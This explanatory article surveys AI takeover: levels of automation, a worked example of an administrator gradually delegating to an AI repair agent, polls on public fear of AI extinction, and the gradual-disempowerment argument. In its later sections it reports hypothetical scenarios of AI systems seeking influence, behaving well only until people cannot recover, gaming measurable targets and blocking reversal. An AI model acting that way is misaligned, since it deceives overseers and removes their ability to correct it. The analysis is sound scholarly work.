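# Public views of AI takeover, and why people often miss the gradual automation of systems they run

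## What automation, delegation and control mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive control over matters that people used to control. Writers have usually imagined a sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize power too quickly for people to respond. More recent work describes a slow one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the slow scenarios, contrasts the rapid seizure of power in older accounts with a process in which people gradually lose influence as the technology advances without interruption.

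*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the slow version of AI takeover. In its scenario, firms and states replace human work with more competitive machine work, and people end up unable to influence what happens to them. This requires no coordinated bid for power by any AI system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) attributes this kind of loss to "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. In a gradual loss of control, people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, without any single decisive event.

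These scenarios can be sorted by cause as well as speed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss, in which an AI system works to undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight for their own reasons. Some slow scenarios end abruptly, when accumulated weaknesses reach a trigger point.

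Slow, passive AI takeover is the hardest kind to tell apart from ordinary working life. Infrastructure consists of the systems that other activities depend on, such as servers, networks, navigation and payments, and the people who maintain it have long automated it piece by piece. Do they notice how much they have handed over, and does it matter if they don't?

### Degrees of automation

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a human formerly carried out. The definition doesn't mention AI, and a thermostat meets it. It applies to functions rather than jobs. A machine can take over one function of a job and leave the rest to a person, so the question of whether a job is automated seldom has a yes-or-no answer.

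Engineers have graded automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI agents that companies build for their own use, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. At the lowest level, the person does everything without the computer's help. A few levels up, the computer suggests an action. At the fifth level it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at the sixth it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts, and at the seventh it acts first and reports afterwards. At the highest level, it acts without regard to the person.

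Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second dimension by dividing work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting), each of which a designer can automate to a different level. A car's navigation system gathers position and traffic data and works out journey times without the driver's help. It suggests a route, which the driver may ignore, and does none of the steering. A single number for "how automated" the drive is would hide these differences. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Someone who now watches a machine do their old task has a new task, which can go wrong in different ways.

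Sheridan later remarked that readers had taken the published levels of automation more seriously than he expected. One weakness of a single scale is that any increase in the machine's control looks like a decrease in the person's, which isn't necessarily true.

A newer scale deals with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, often many in a row, rather than only answering questions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. The user may be an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, an approver who signs off on consequential steps, or an observer who can only watch and press an emergency off-switch. (In IT work, and in everything that follows, "operator" has a broader meaning: a person responsible for keeping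 a system running.)

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. Capability is therefore a poor guide to how much people have entrusted to a machine. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day without supervision.

### Five questions about control

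Delegation means giving a person or machine the authority to act on one's behalf. It overlaps with automation, but either can happen without the other. A manager who asks a colleague to handle the invoices has delegated the work without automating it. Less obviously, a supplier can automate a task by changing a default setting, without the person who used to do the task deciding to hand it over.

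Control is harder to pin down. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that much of the literature on losing control never says what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and reliably to achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and nobody controls an honest lottery win, because no method produces it reliably. Between those extremes, control requires several things at once:

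- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the plan;
- parts that do not pull against one another.

On this account, control also depends on who is meant and at what level. A delivery company controls its routes and schedules, and its driver controls the truck. The driver did not design the brakes and can only use them, check them and report faults. Chin and colleagues conclude that losing control at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. They add that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any machine gaining it.

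"Who is in control?" therefore runs together at least five questions about any piece of work:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who chooses the action?
3. Who must approve it?
4. Who would notice an error?
5. Who could do the work by hand?

A person can have some kinds of control over a system without having others. They may set the goal without choosing the action. They may hold the formal right to approve an action but approve it without looking, a danger that Feng and colleagues call rubber-stamping. Doing the work by hand takes skill, access and time, and a person can keep the access long after losing the skill.

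### One administrator over several years

Suppose one administrator runs the web service of a small online shop. At first she does everything herself, but over some years she makes six additions. Several steps in this invented example follow the documented behaviour of real products.

She begins with scheduled backups, which copy the shop's data every night. Automatic updates come next, and she may never actively choose them. Ubuntu's *Security updates*, part of the manual for a common server operating system, states that default installations since version 18.04 apply security updates daily. The feature logs each run in detail. The administrator can block particular packages or turn off automatic updates entirely if she knows the feature exists.

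Her third addition is the automatic renewal of certificates, the files that let a visitor's browser confirm that it has reached the real shop over an encrypted connection. The certificate issuer Let's Encrypt started in 2015 with a lifetime of 90 days, which its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* describes as short enough to encourage automation but long enough to leave manual renewal possible. Industry rules will cap lifetimes at 47 days from March 2029, and Let's Encrypt will go down to 45 by February 2028. Hoffman-Andrews (2026), in *Shorter Certificate Lifetimes and Rate Limits*, expects renewal to move from about day 60 of a certificate's life to about day 30. An administrator could still renew by hand, but she would have to do it roughly twelve times a year instead of six, and each change in the rules gives her more reason to automate.

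The same service shows how the answer to the fourth question can change without any action on her part. Let's Encrypt used to email subscribers 20 days and again 7 days before a certificate expired, and its *Expiration Emails* page advised them to treat the messages only as a warning to check on their automation. The emails stopped on 4 June 2025, so anyone who still wants such a warning has to arrange another. In *Expiration Notification Service Has Ended*, Aas (2025) cited privacy and cost among the reasons, but listed first that more and more subscribers had reliable automation. The spread of automatic renewal helped to justify removing a warning that told people when automatic renewal had failed.

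Next she sets up automatic scaling, with a rule that rents extra servers when traffic rises and releases them when it falls. Then she installs software that passes on the alerts it ranks as urgent and holds back the rest.

The last example is an AI agent that applies fixes. Microsoft offers one for services on its Azure cloud platform, named after site reliability engineers, who keep large online services working, largely by automating their upkeep. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings. In review mode, the agent investigates a fault and proposes a fix, which a person must approve before it goes ahead. In autonomous mode, it acts at once and reports what it did. Microsoft recommends review mode for incidents on live systems and for security alerts. It also advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then let it act autonomously on whatever they consistently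 approve.

The table gives the agent two rows, one for each setting.

| Stage | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the action? | Who must approve it? | Who would notice an error? | Who could do it by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All work by hand | Administrator | Administrator | Administrator | Administrator, or customers | Administrator |
| Scheduled backups | Administrator | Administrator, once, when she writes the schedule | Nobody, run by run | Administrator, if she reads the log or tries to restore a copy | Administrator, easily |
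| Automatic updates | Administrator, or the supplier through a default | Supplier picks the updates; software installs them | Nobody, unless she blocks a package | Administrator through the log, or customers if the shop breaks | Administrator, with a few commands |
| Certificate renewal | Administrator; outside rules fix the deadline | Renewal software | Nobody | Her own monitoring if she has set it up; otherwise visitors | Administrator, if she remembers the steps |
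| Automatic scaling | Administrator, through a target and a spending limit | Scaling rule, minute by minute | Nobody, within the limit | Administrator, from slow pages or the bill | Administrator, but more slowly and not at night |
| Alert sorting | Administrator, who says what counts as urgent | Sorting software | Nobody | Administrator for alerts that reach her; perhaps nobody for the rest | Administrator, if the raw alerts are few enough to read |
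| AI agent, review mode | Administrator, in general terms | Agent proposes | Administrator | Administrator, if she examines the proposal | Administrator, with less practice |
| AI agent, autonomous mode | Administrator, in general terms | Agent | Nobody | Administrator, if she checks the agent's reports; otherwise customers | Uncertain; she may not have made a repair for months |

No single row looks like a handover. Each addition solves a problem she has, and she could still undo it on the day she makes it. Her name is in the first column of every row. She would notice the change only if she read down the other columns, and nothing in her working week gives her a reason to do that.

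Her control also doesn't decline steadily. She stops approving routine work almost at once, when the backups are automated, and nobody would call that reckless. She starts approving actions again when the agent arrives in review mode, so the most advanced machine in the story at first gives her more say over individual actions than the scaling rule did. But in Microsoft's product, the approval buttons cover only operations on the Azure infrastructure, and the agent can send emails or post messages without approval. The agent as a whole starts in review mode by default, while its incident response plans and scheduled tasks start in autonomous mode.

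The alert sorter deserves more suspicion than it looks likely to get. It changes nothing on any server, and of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, it takes over mainly the analysis of information. But every later judgement she makes about the health of the shop depends on which alerts it lets through.

By Chin and colleagues' definition, she may have gained some control, since the shop stays open more reliably and she still decides what it is for. But her sensing and her capacity to step in have weakened. Two administrators with identical tables could also differ in whether they can take the work back. One who restores a backup every few months, reads the agent's reports and sometimes makes a repair herself has delegated the work and could resume it, while one who does none of this may discover during a failure that she cannot.

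### Ordinary automation and AI

Most of this story involves no AI. Backups, updates, certificate renewal and simple scaling rules follow fixed instructions, and alert sorting may or may not use a learned model. Microsoft says that ordinary scripts run the same action regardless of context, whereas its agent takes into account the findings of its investigation and past incidents. The agent might respond to the same symptom with a restart on one occasion and extra capacity on another.

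This is a vendor's description of its own product, but the distinction matters for the second question. When the administrator writes a script, she chooses the action in advance and can read the script later to see what it will do. The agent chooses the action during the incident, and she cannot list its possible choices beforehand. AI therefore moves the choice of action further from her than a script does. The approval of routine actions and much of the noticing had already moved away from her. Someone who watches only for the arrival of AI will see the last two rows of the table and miss the five before them.

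Nobody deceived this administrator, and she made nearly all the changes herself, so "failing to notice" could mean three things here. She might not know that a function runs automatically, as with an update setting that came with the server. She might know about every addition but never have considered them together. Or she might see the whole arrangement clearly and still check it less than its chance of error warrants, which researchers call automation complacency. Kulveit and colleagues asked whether humanity would notice a gradual disempowerment and coordinate to stop it, and answered "Not necessarily". A web shop is far smaller than a civilisation, and small delegations need not add up to a large loss. Even in the shop, whether her inattention matters depends mostly on the last two columns, which cover how soon someone would detect a fault and whether anyone could then do the work.

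## What the public expects an AI takeover to look like

The web-shop administrator handed over her work piece by piece, and no machine attacked her. Pollsters mostly ask the public about the destruction of humanity instead. They did so repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warned that AI could kill everyone.

### How many people expect a catastrophe

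Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added the three groups together, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes the result as "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day."

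That sentence is accurate if readers take "could" to mean only that the outcome is possible. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) also refers to risk, but *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) refers to terror, which these answers don't measure. The largest of the three groups chose the mildest answer, and people can see a moderate risk of something without expecting it to happen. If Politico had counted only people who saw at least a "significant risk", the figure would have been 37%, a minority.

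Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* quotes the labels on the scale as "moderate risk", "significant risk" and "almost certain". Only the 17% who picked "almost certain" said they expect AI to destroy humanity. Those who picked either of the other two labels were rating the size of the risk.

Other polls of Americans worded the question differently. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports how many registered voters thought extinction by AI was likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes a poll by ABC, the Washington Post and the research firm Ipsos, in which people rated extinction alongside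 other risks. The poll's margin of error was two points, according to The Pulse of NH, which reprinted the report with the poll's method.

| Poll | Fieldwork in 2026 | Sample | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Blaze, on Politico's poll | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Destruction of humanity is almost certain | 17% |
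| The same | The same | The same | At least a significant risk | 37% |
| The same | The same | The same | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | US adults | Very concerned about human survival | 38% |
| The same | The same | The same | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| ABC News | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

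Differences in dates and samples may explain some of the gap between 17% and 73%. But Politico's respondents alone yield 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers one counts. Quinnipiac hedged its question twice, with "could" and "potentially", and asked about concern rather than probability. People can be concerned about something they think will never happen.

Jain's poll also gives some indication of how firmly people hold these beliefs. Only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. So a large majority of those who thought extinction likely put at least two other issues ahead of it. They may think extinction is far off, or that no vote could prevent it. Some may have made up an answer on the spot to a question they had never considered.

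The wording of a poll question can also prompt fear. *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, a poll that the advocacy group Demand Progress published in October 2025, asked whether AI could "in the next few years" have dangerous uses. The question then gave examples, including developing nuclear and biological weapons and blackmailing users. In response, 63% said yes and 17% said no. The 63% matches Politico's figure by coincidence, and it concerns misuse and dangerous behaviour rather than the end of humanity.

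Answers about what to do show the same sensitivity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Two weeks later, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% preferred to slow down. A temporary stop with a purpose attracts more people than a permanent one.

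It is therefore hard to say how much the September warnings changed public opinion. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and Android Central reported that most already thought AI would surpass ordinary people and might one day destroy humanity. In September 2026, Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 53%, little changed since March. The question was about daily life rather than extinction, but if the warnings had alarmed people enough to transform opinion, that share should have risen at least a little.

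### Polls outside the United States

Public First ran the Politico survey in six Western countries. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*, from the French technology site Clubic, gives the results for 2,094 adults in France. There, 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk, almost exactly the American share. Fewer were certain, at 12.2%, and 23.5% saw a significant risk. Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to see at least a moderate risk. Each country got the same questionnaire over the same three days, so wording alone cannot explain these differences.

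Of the French respondents, 49.2% thought that AI company employees who warn of extinction sincerely believe in the danger, while 25.4% thought the warnings were a marketing ploy to make the products look powerful.

The warnings appear to have changed behaviour in Britain. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September Opinium poll in which almost one in four people said the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it, though the vast majority of them had only cut back. Of all respondents, 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and 18% wanted development to stop altogether.

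An Australian poll by Resolve Political Monitor found that 23% of AI users consider AI a danger to humanity and society, compared with 60% of non-users, according to *Người dân Australia gia tăng lo ngại về AI* from Vietnam's national broadcaster, VOV. Using AI may ease people's fears. But some of LBC's respondents cut back on AI after the warnings, which suggests that fear can also turn users into non-users. That would produce the same gap.

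### Revolt, misuse or dependence

People can imagine AI causing extinction in several ways. When Quinnipiac asked which of two worried them more, 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked autonomous AI agents. CBS asked about each worry separately and found that most Americans feared AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more feared people using models to harm others. The two results are compatible because a majority can worry about a machine revolt even if only a minority name it as their greater fear.

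Many people also distrust those who build AI systems. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging AI's use. 78% of respondents thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they wanted to replace human workers. A company that used AI to dominate a society would not be an AI takeover in the strict sense, since people would still hold the power, but everyone else might find it hard to tell the difference.

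A third possibility is that people come to rely on AI until they cannot manage without it. In the largest survey to ask about this, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that 64% feared AI would eliminate jobs, 56% that people would lose the ability to think for themselves, and 52% that misinformation would spread. The least common fear, at 27%, was that a rogue AI would destroy civilisation.

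Anthropic has mixed interests in these answers, because it sells AI but its chief executive has called for slower development on safety grounds. The company noted that 54% of people who use AI daily at work feared job losses, compared with 70% of people who never use it, and suggested that experience reduces the fear. That conclusion is convenient for a company that sells AI, and as with the Australian figures, the difference may arise because frightened people avoid using AI.

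The question format may also have affected the results. Respondents to Anthropic's survey named their three biggest hopes for AI. If they could also name only three fears, a rogue AI could finish last even among people who took it seriously but thought job loss more pressing. Politico's rating had no such limit, so respondents could call every danger on the list significant. Comparing Anthropic's 27% with Politico's 63% is therefore weak evidence of whether fear rose between the two surveys.

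The ABC poll offers a better comparison because its respondents rated each risk separately, and it had a different sponsor and ran in a different season. The risk most often rated high was the hacking of secure computer systems, at 73%. The poll also found that 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33% a high risk of extinction. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech account of the poll, describes the counted answers as "high or very high". In both surveys, the share concerned about dependence is 29 points higher than the share concerned about catastrophe, so Anthropic's sponsorship or question format is unlikely to have created that order.

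People who answer in their own words also bring up dependence. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* lists the decline of human skills and critical thinking as a recurring theme in these answers, after misinformation. Others think first of work. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, said his main concern was people losing their jobs, including him. He imagined self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night.

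Of these polls, ABC's comes closest to comparing a gradual scenario with a catastrophic one, but its pair of ratings is an imperfect substitute for a direct comparison. Extinction could happen slowly, and people could lose the ability to decide without AI even if no takeover followed. A direct test would describe a rapid seizure of power and a slow handover and ask which seems more likely, but none of the published results discussed here comes from such a question.

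The fear of dependence also covers only part of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described, which happens through firms and states. Dependence affects individuals, who might blame a chatbot for the loss of their ability to think or decide. A parent can worry about a child who no longer writes essays unaided but never wonder who checks the software behind a payment system.

Anthropic's survey suggests that people who worry about depending on AI may be less likely to rely on it. Among the 56% who feared dependence in thinking, about one in five said they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow, while roughly a third of the unworried 44% said they would feel the disruption. About 11% of the whole sample were therefore worried and reliant, and about 15% were reliant but unworried. These percentages are rounded, and people can count only the AI they know they use, but a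 majority of those who considered themselves reliant did not list dependence among their fears.

### Whether humanlike language feeds the fear

News reports often describe AI as thinking, deciding or wanting. Critics argue that this anthropomorphic language distorts what people believe about AI. If they're right, this language might explain why so many people picture a machine acting on its own. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the critics' claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, with 815 people living in the United States.

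Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles, then answered again. Four groups read neutral explanations of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (such as those that choose videos for viewers). Half of these readers saw wording that described the systems as if they were human. For example, they read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version referred to the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group of 97 people read articles that explicitly warned of catastrophe.

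Hou and colleagues measured fear of losing control by asking people how far they agreed with several statements, including one that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. They compared the groups using Bayes factors, which express how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect, as well as evidence that there is one. It can also be inconclusive.

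The evidence favoured no meaningful effect of humanlike wording on fear of losing control, both for recommendation systems and language models combined and for recommendation systems alone. The result for language models alone was inconclusive, which matters because most current warnings concern chatbots and agents. The experiment covered a single reading session, so years of exposure to such language could still have an effect.

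Participants who read the explicit warnings afterwards judged AI's effect on society less favourably (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (a factor of about 37). They also used more humanlike language to describe AI. The evidence on whether their views about loss of control changed was again inconclusive.

That last result is especially hard to interpret because Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after the reading, in a fixed order. When two groups answer the same statements, any difference in how easy the statements are to agree with cancels out. The warning group could only be compared with its own earlier answers, so a harsher second set of statements could hide a rise in fear or look like one. Politico's poll was conducted during a week of such warnings, and this experiment can't show how much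 the coverage raised its numbers.

### Which decisions people want humans to keep

In a poll published on 8 October by the Associated Press and the NORC research centre, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect the country's workers, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times. People can consider human control important without believing that anyone is about to lose it. The phrase "human control" is also vague, and respondents may have had anything in mind from an emergency off-switch to a doctor's signature.

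Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked about particular decisions instead. They surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after the launch. They told respondents to think of systems already in use and their obvious successors, and to set aside fictional machines such as HAL 9000, so the answers concern ordinary automation rather than a takeover.

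For each of seven decisions, respondents chose among four arrangements, a short version of Sheridan's levels. Across all seven, the share who wanted a human to decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. Support for a human decision with AI advice barely changed, from 42% to 41%. Support for letting AI decide while a person always checks fell from 30% to 26%. Support for letting AI decide alone fell from 8% to 7%, which was not statistically significant. Each survey measured opinion at only one point in time, so the two can't prove that ChatGPT caused the shift. Other things changed in those 17 months, including a sharp rise in Swiss news coverage of AI.

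Attitudes varied widely around the averages, depending on the decision. In 2023 about 40% wanted only humans involved in releasing prisoners, ending a course of therapy, choosing job applicants or making a medical diagnosis. Only about 3% would accept AI ending therapy without human oversight. People were less opposed to using AI for insurance premiums and for detecting fake news on social networks, although opposition grew there too.

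Americans similarly distinguish between using AI and putting it in charge. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole. Personal use of AI rose to 68%, from 45% in late 2024, and 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use it. Someone can use AI every day to draft letters and still want a person to decide who gets parole.

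People in both countries are most reluctant to give AI single, weighty decisions about a person that an identifiable official or doctor would otherwise make. But around 40% of the Swiss respondents found AI entirely acceptable for detecting fake news, even though such a filter, like the administrator's alert sorter, determines what people see before they make their own judgements.

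## The argument that control passes to machines in small steps

People guard major individual decisions more closely than the sorting, scheduling and drafting around them. Writers who expect a gradual loss of control think the danger lies in handing that routine work to machines. People have feared becoming dependent on machines for more than 160 years.

### From Samuel Butler to Bill Joy

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which described machines as a form of life descended from the lever and the wedge. "Day by day, however, the machines are gaining ground upon us," Butler wrote in a passage that The Marginalian (2022) reprints, and he pointed to the growing number of people who spent their lives tending them. He thought machines also depended on people, who still had to build new ones. According to Osborne,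 in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, Butler signed the letter "Cellarius" and later reused it in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909) imagines how such dependence might end. People live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food and conversation. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more. When it begins to fail, people complain at first and then get used to the faults, while the apparatus that should repair it is breaking down too.

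In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) offered a reason people might not see such a change coming. He argued that technologies had become so much a part of everyday life that they were "virtually invisible", and that people accepted the disruption technologies caused because nobody asked whether anything else was possible. He doubted that more research data would help, because people lacked a way to make sense of what they already knew.

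The best-known version of the argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. The Washington Post (1995) and the New York Times published his manifesto under duress to try to end the attacks. In paragraph 173, Kaczynski argued that humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that it had to accept their decisions, without people knowingly giving machines power or machines seizing it. People would adopt machine-made decisions because these gave better results. Eventually the system would be too complex for anyone to run, and turning the machines off would "amount to suicide".

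*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the passage to a much larger audience. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names Kaczynski as its author only on the next page. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but felt he had to confront the reasoning. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had seized on this one quotation, although Joy's main concern was technology that could copy itself.

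Joy also put his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about humans merging with robots, and he seemed at peace with it. Someone who fears a gradual loss of control would say the harm happens because people get used to each change.

Kaczynski wrote almost nothing about competition in his passage, but later writers put it at the centre of the argument. Joy found the idea in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared robot industries to the mammals that crossed a land bridge into South America and displaced its marsupials. Moravec thought robot industries would displace people in the same way in a completely free market. He added that governments don't allow such markets, and that taxes and laws might support the human population for a long while.

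### The modern argument, step by step

Three works from the past decade develop the argument. *What failure looks like* (2019) is an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The others are the paper on gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues and *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat the problem as a matter of national security. Taken together, they support five steps:

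1. Each delegation helps the person who makes it.
2. Those who refuse to delegate fall behind competitors who do.
3. Human skills and other alternatives to the machines decay.
4. The systems become too complex for people to run by hand.
5. People therefore end up unable to take control back, though nobody chose that outcome.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine people delegating emails and administrative tasks to machines first, then complex projects, whole departments and supply chains. The machines only have to do each job better or more cheaply than the people who did it before, even if they make mistakes.

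Competition then limits how long anyone can resist automation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. Employers must also pay human workers a minimum wage, make social security contributions and meet safety standards, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. A firm that insists on strict human oversight could lose business to one that doesn't. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply the same reasoning to armed forces, arguing that a military without automated defences would be outmatched.

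Skills may start to decay before machines take over the work. If firms and workers expect a machine to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in the skills it requires. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Fewer people then know how to do the task, which strengthens the case for automating it.

On complexity, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a heavily automated economy to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense cost. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that financial markets could move too fast for humans to participate, and that AI could draft laws that citizens would need AI to interpret.

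Christiano explained the last step in an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk. Once people have delegated enough work, he said, they have no other way to get it done, and the machine workforce is powerful enough to stop them from reversing course. The second obstacle depends on the machines resisting, but the lack of an alternative would trap people even if every machine were obedient.

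### What changes if everyone notices

Inattention would speed up several of these steps, but the argument mostly survives without it.

| Step | Does it need people not to notice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delegation helps | No | The benefit is why people delegate |
| 2. Refusers fall behind | No | A firm that sees a rival pull ahead has more reason to follow |
| 3. Skills and alternatives decay | Partly | Someone who notices can keep practising, but firms may knowingly stop training people |
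| 4. Systems become too complex | No | Knowing that a system is too complex doesn't make it simpler, though people may miss the point at which they can no longer cope |
| 5. Nobody chooses the outcome | Only if people who noticed could agree to stop, or could stop alone | Without that, each can see the outcome coming and still contribute to it |

Competition can push firms to hand control to machines even when everyone involved understands what is happening. In an invented example, two rival firms each pay someone to check every decision their machines make, and each earns 10. If one firm drops the checks, it earns 14 and the other earns 5. If both drop them, each earns 8. A firm therefore earns more by dropping the checks whether its rival keeps them (14 rather than 10) or drops them (8 rather than 5). Two fully informed managers will both drop the checks, and both firms will earn less than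 they did at the start. Warning the managers wouldn't change this, because they already know the outcome.

But the result depends on the numbers. Suppose unchecked mistakes cost a firm 5 on average in lost customers or fines. A firm that drops the checks now earns 9 instead of 10 if its rival keeps them, and 3 instead of 5 if its rival doesn't. Both firms will therefore keep their checks, even without an agreement. So competition erodes human oversight only where oversight costs more than the mistakes it prevents. Kulveit and colleagues are in effect predicting that AI will become good enough, and fast enough, for human checks to cost more than they save in most kinds of work.

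Noticing gradual automation is therefore most useful to people who can act on it. The web-shop administrator can restore a manual step on her own if she accepts some extra work, but a firm in a price war may need its rivals to do the same, or a law that requires them to.

### Where the three accounts differ

Christiano argues that machine learning favours goals that can be measured over a short time, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime, so an automated police system might learn to suppress complaints. People would spot some of these failures and set better targets, which Christiano expects to work for a while. Eventually, making these corrections would become too complex for people, and they would hand that work over to machines too.

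In his scenario, many people would vaguely sense that something had gone wrong, while others would point out, correctly, that they were getting richer. He writes that "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure. Even experts could reasonably disagree about whether the machines' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

Christiano also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, behave well as long as that serves them, and stop behaving well once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He also notes that if people fix every small failure promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a larger response.

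Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no machine seeks influence. In their view, economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. Governments funded by oil can be less responsive, and one funded by taxes on AI profits might become similar. Butler's machines needed people to build more of them, and Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens to people once they are no longer needed in this way.

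This leads to a disagreement about the remedy. Christiano presented his scenarios as the most important problems if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues think solving it wouldn't be enough, because every AI system could follow its instructions while the economy as a whole drifted away from human interests. If they are right, an operator could inspect each machine, find nothing wrong, and miss the problem.

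Prosperity could also hide the loss of control. In the milder scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the gradual scenario to one in which AI takes people's jobs until they cannot afford to live. That version is easier to model, but it leaves out the case in which people live well and have little say, which would attract much less attention than mass unemployment.

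*Superintelligence Strategy* treats the erosion of control as only one of three ways humans could lose control. The other two are someone deliberately releasing a dangerous AI agent and automated AI research advancing faster than its safeguards. This erosion may not be very gradual, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that automation could affect entire sectors at once.

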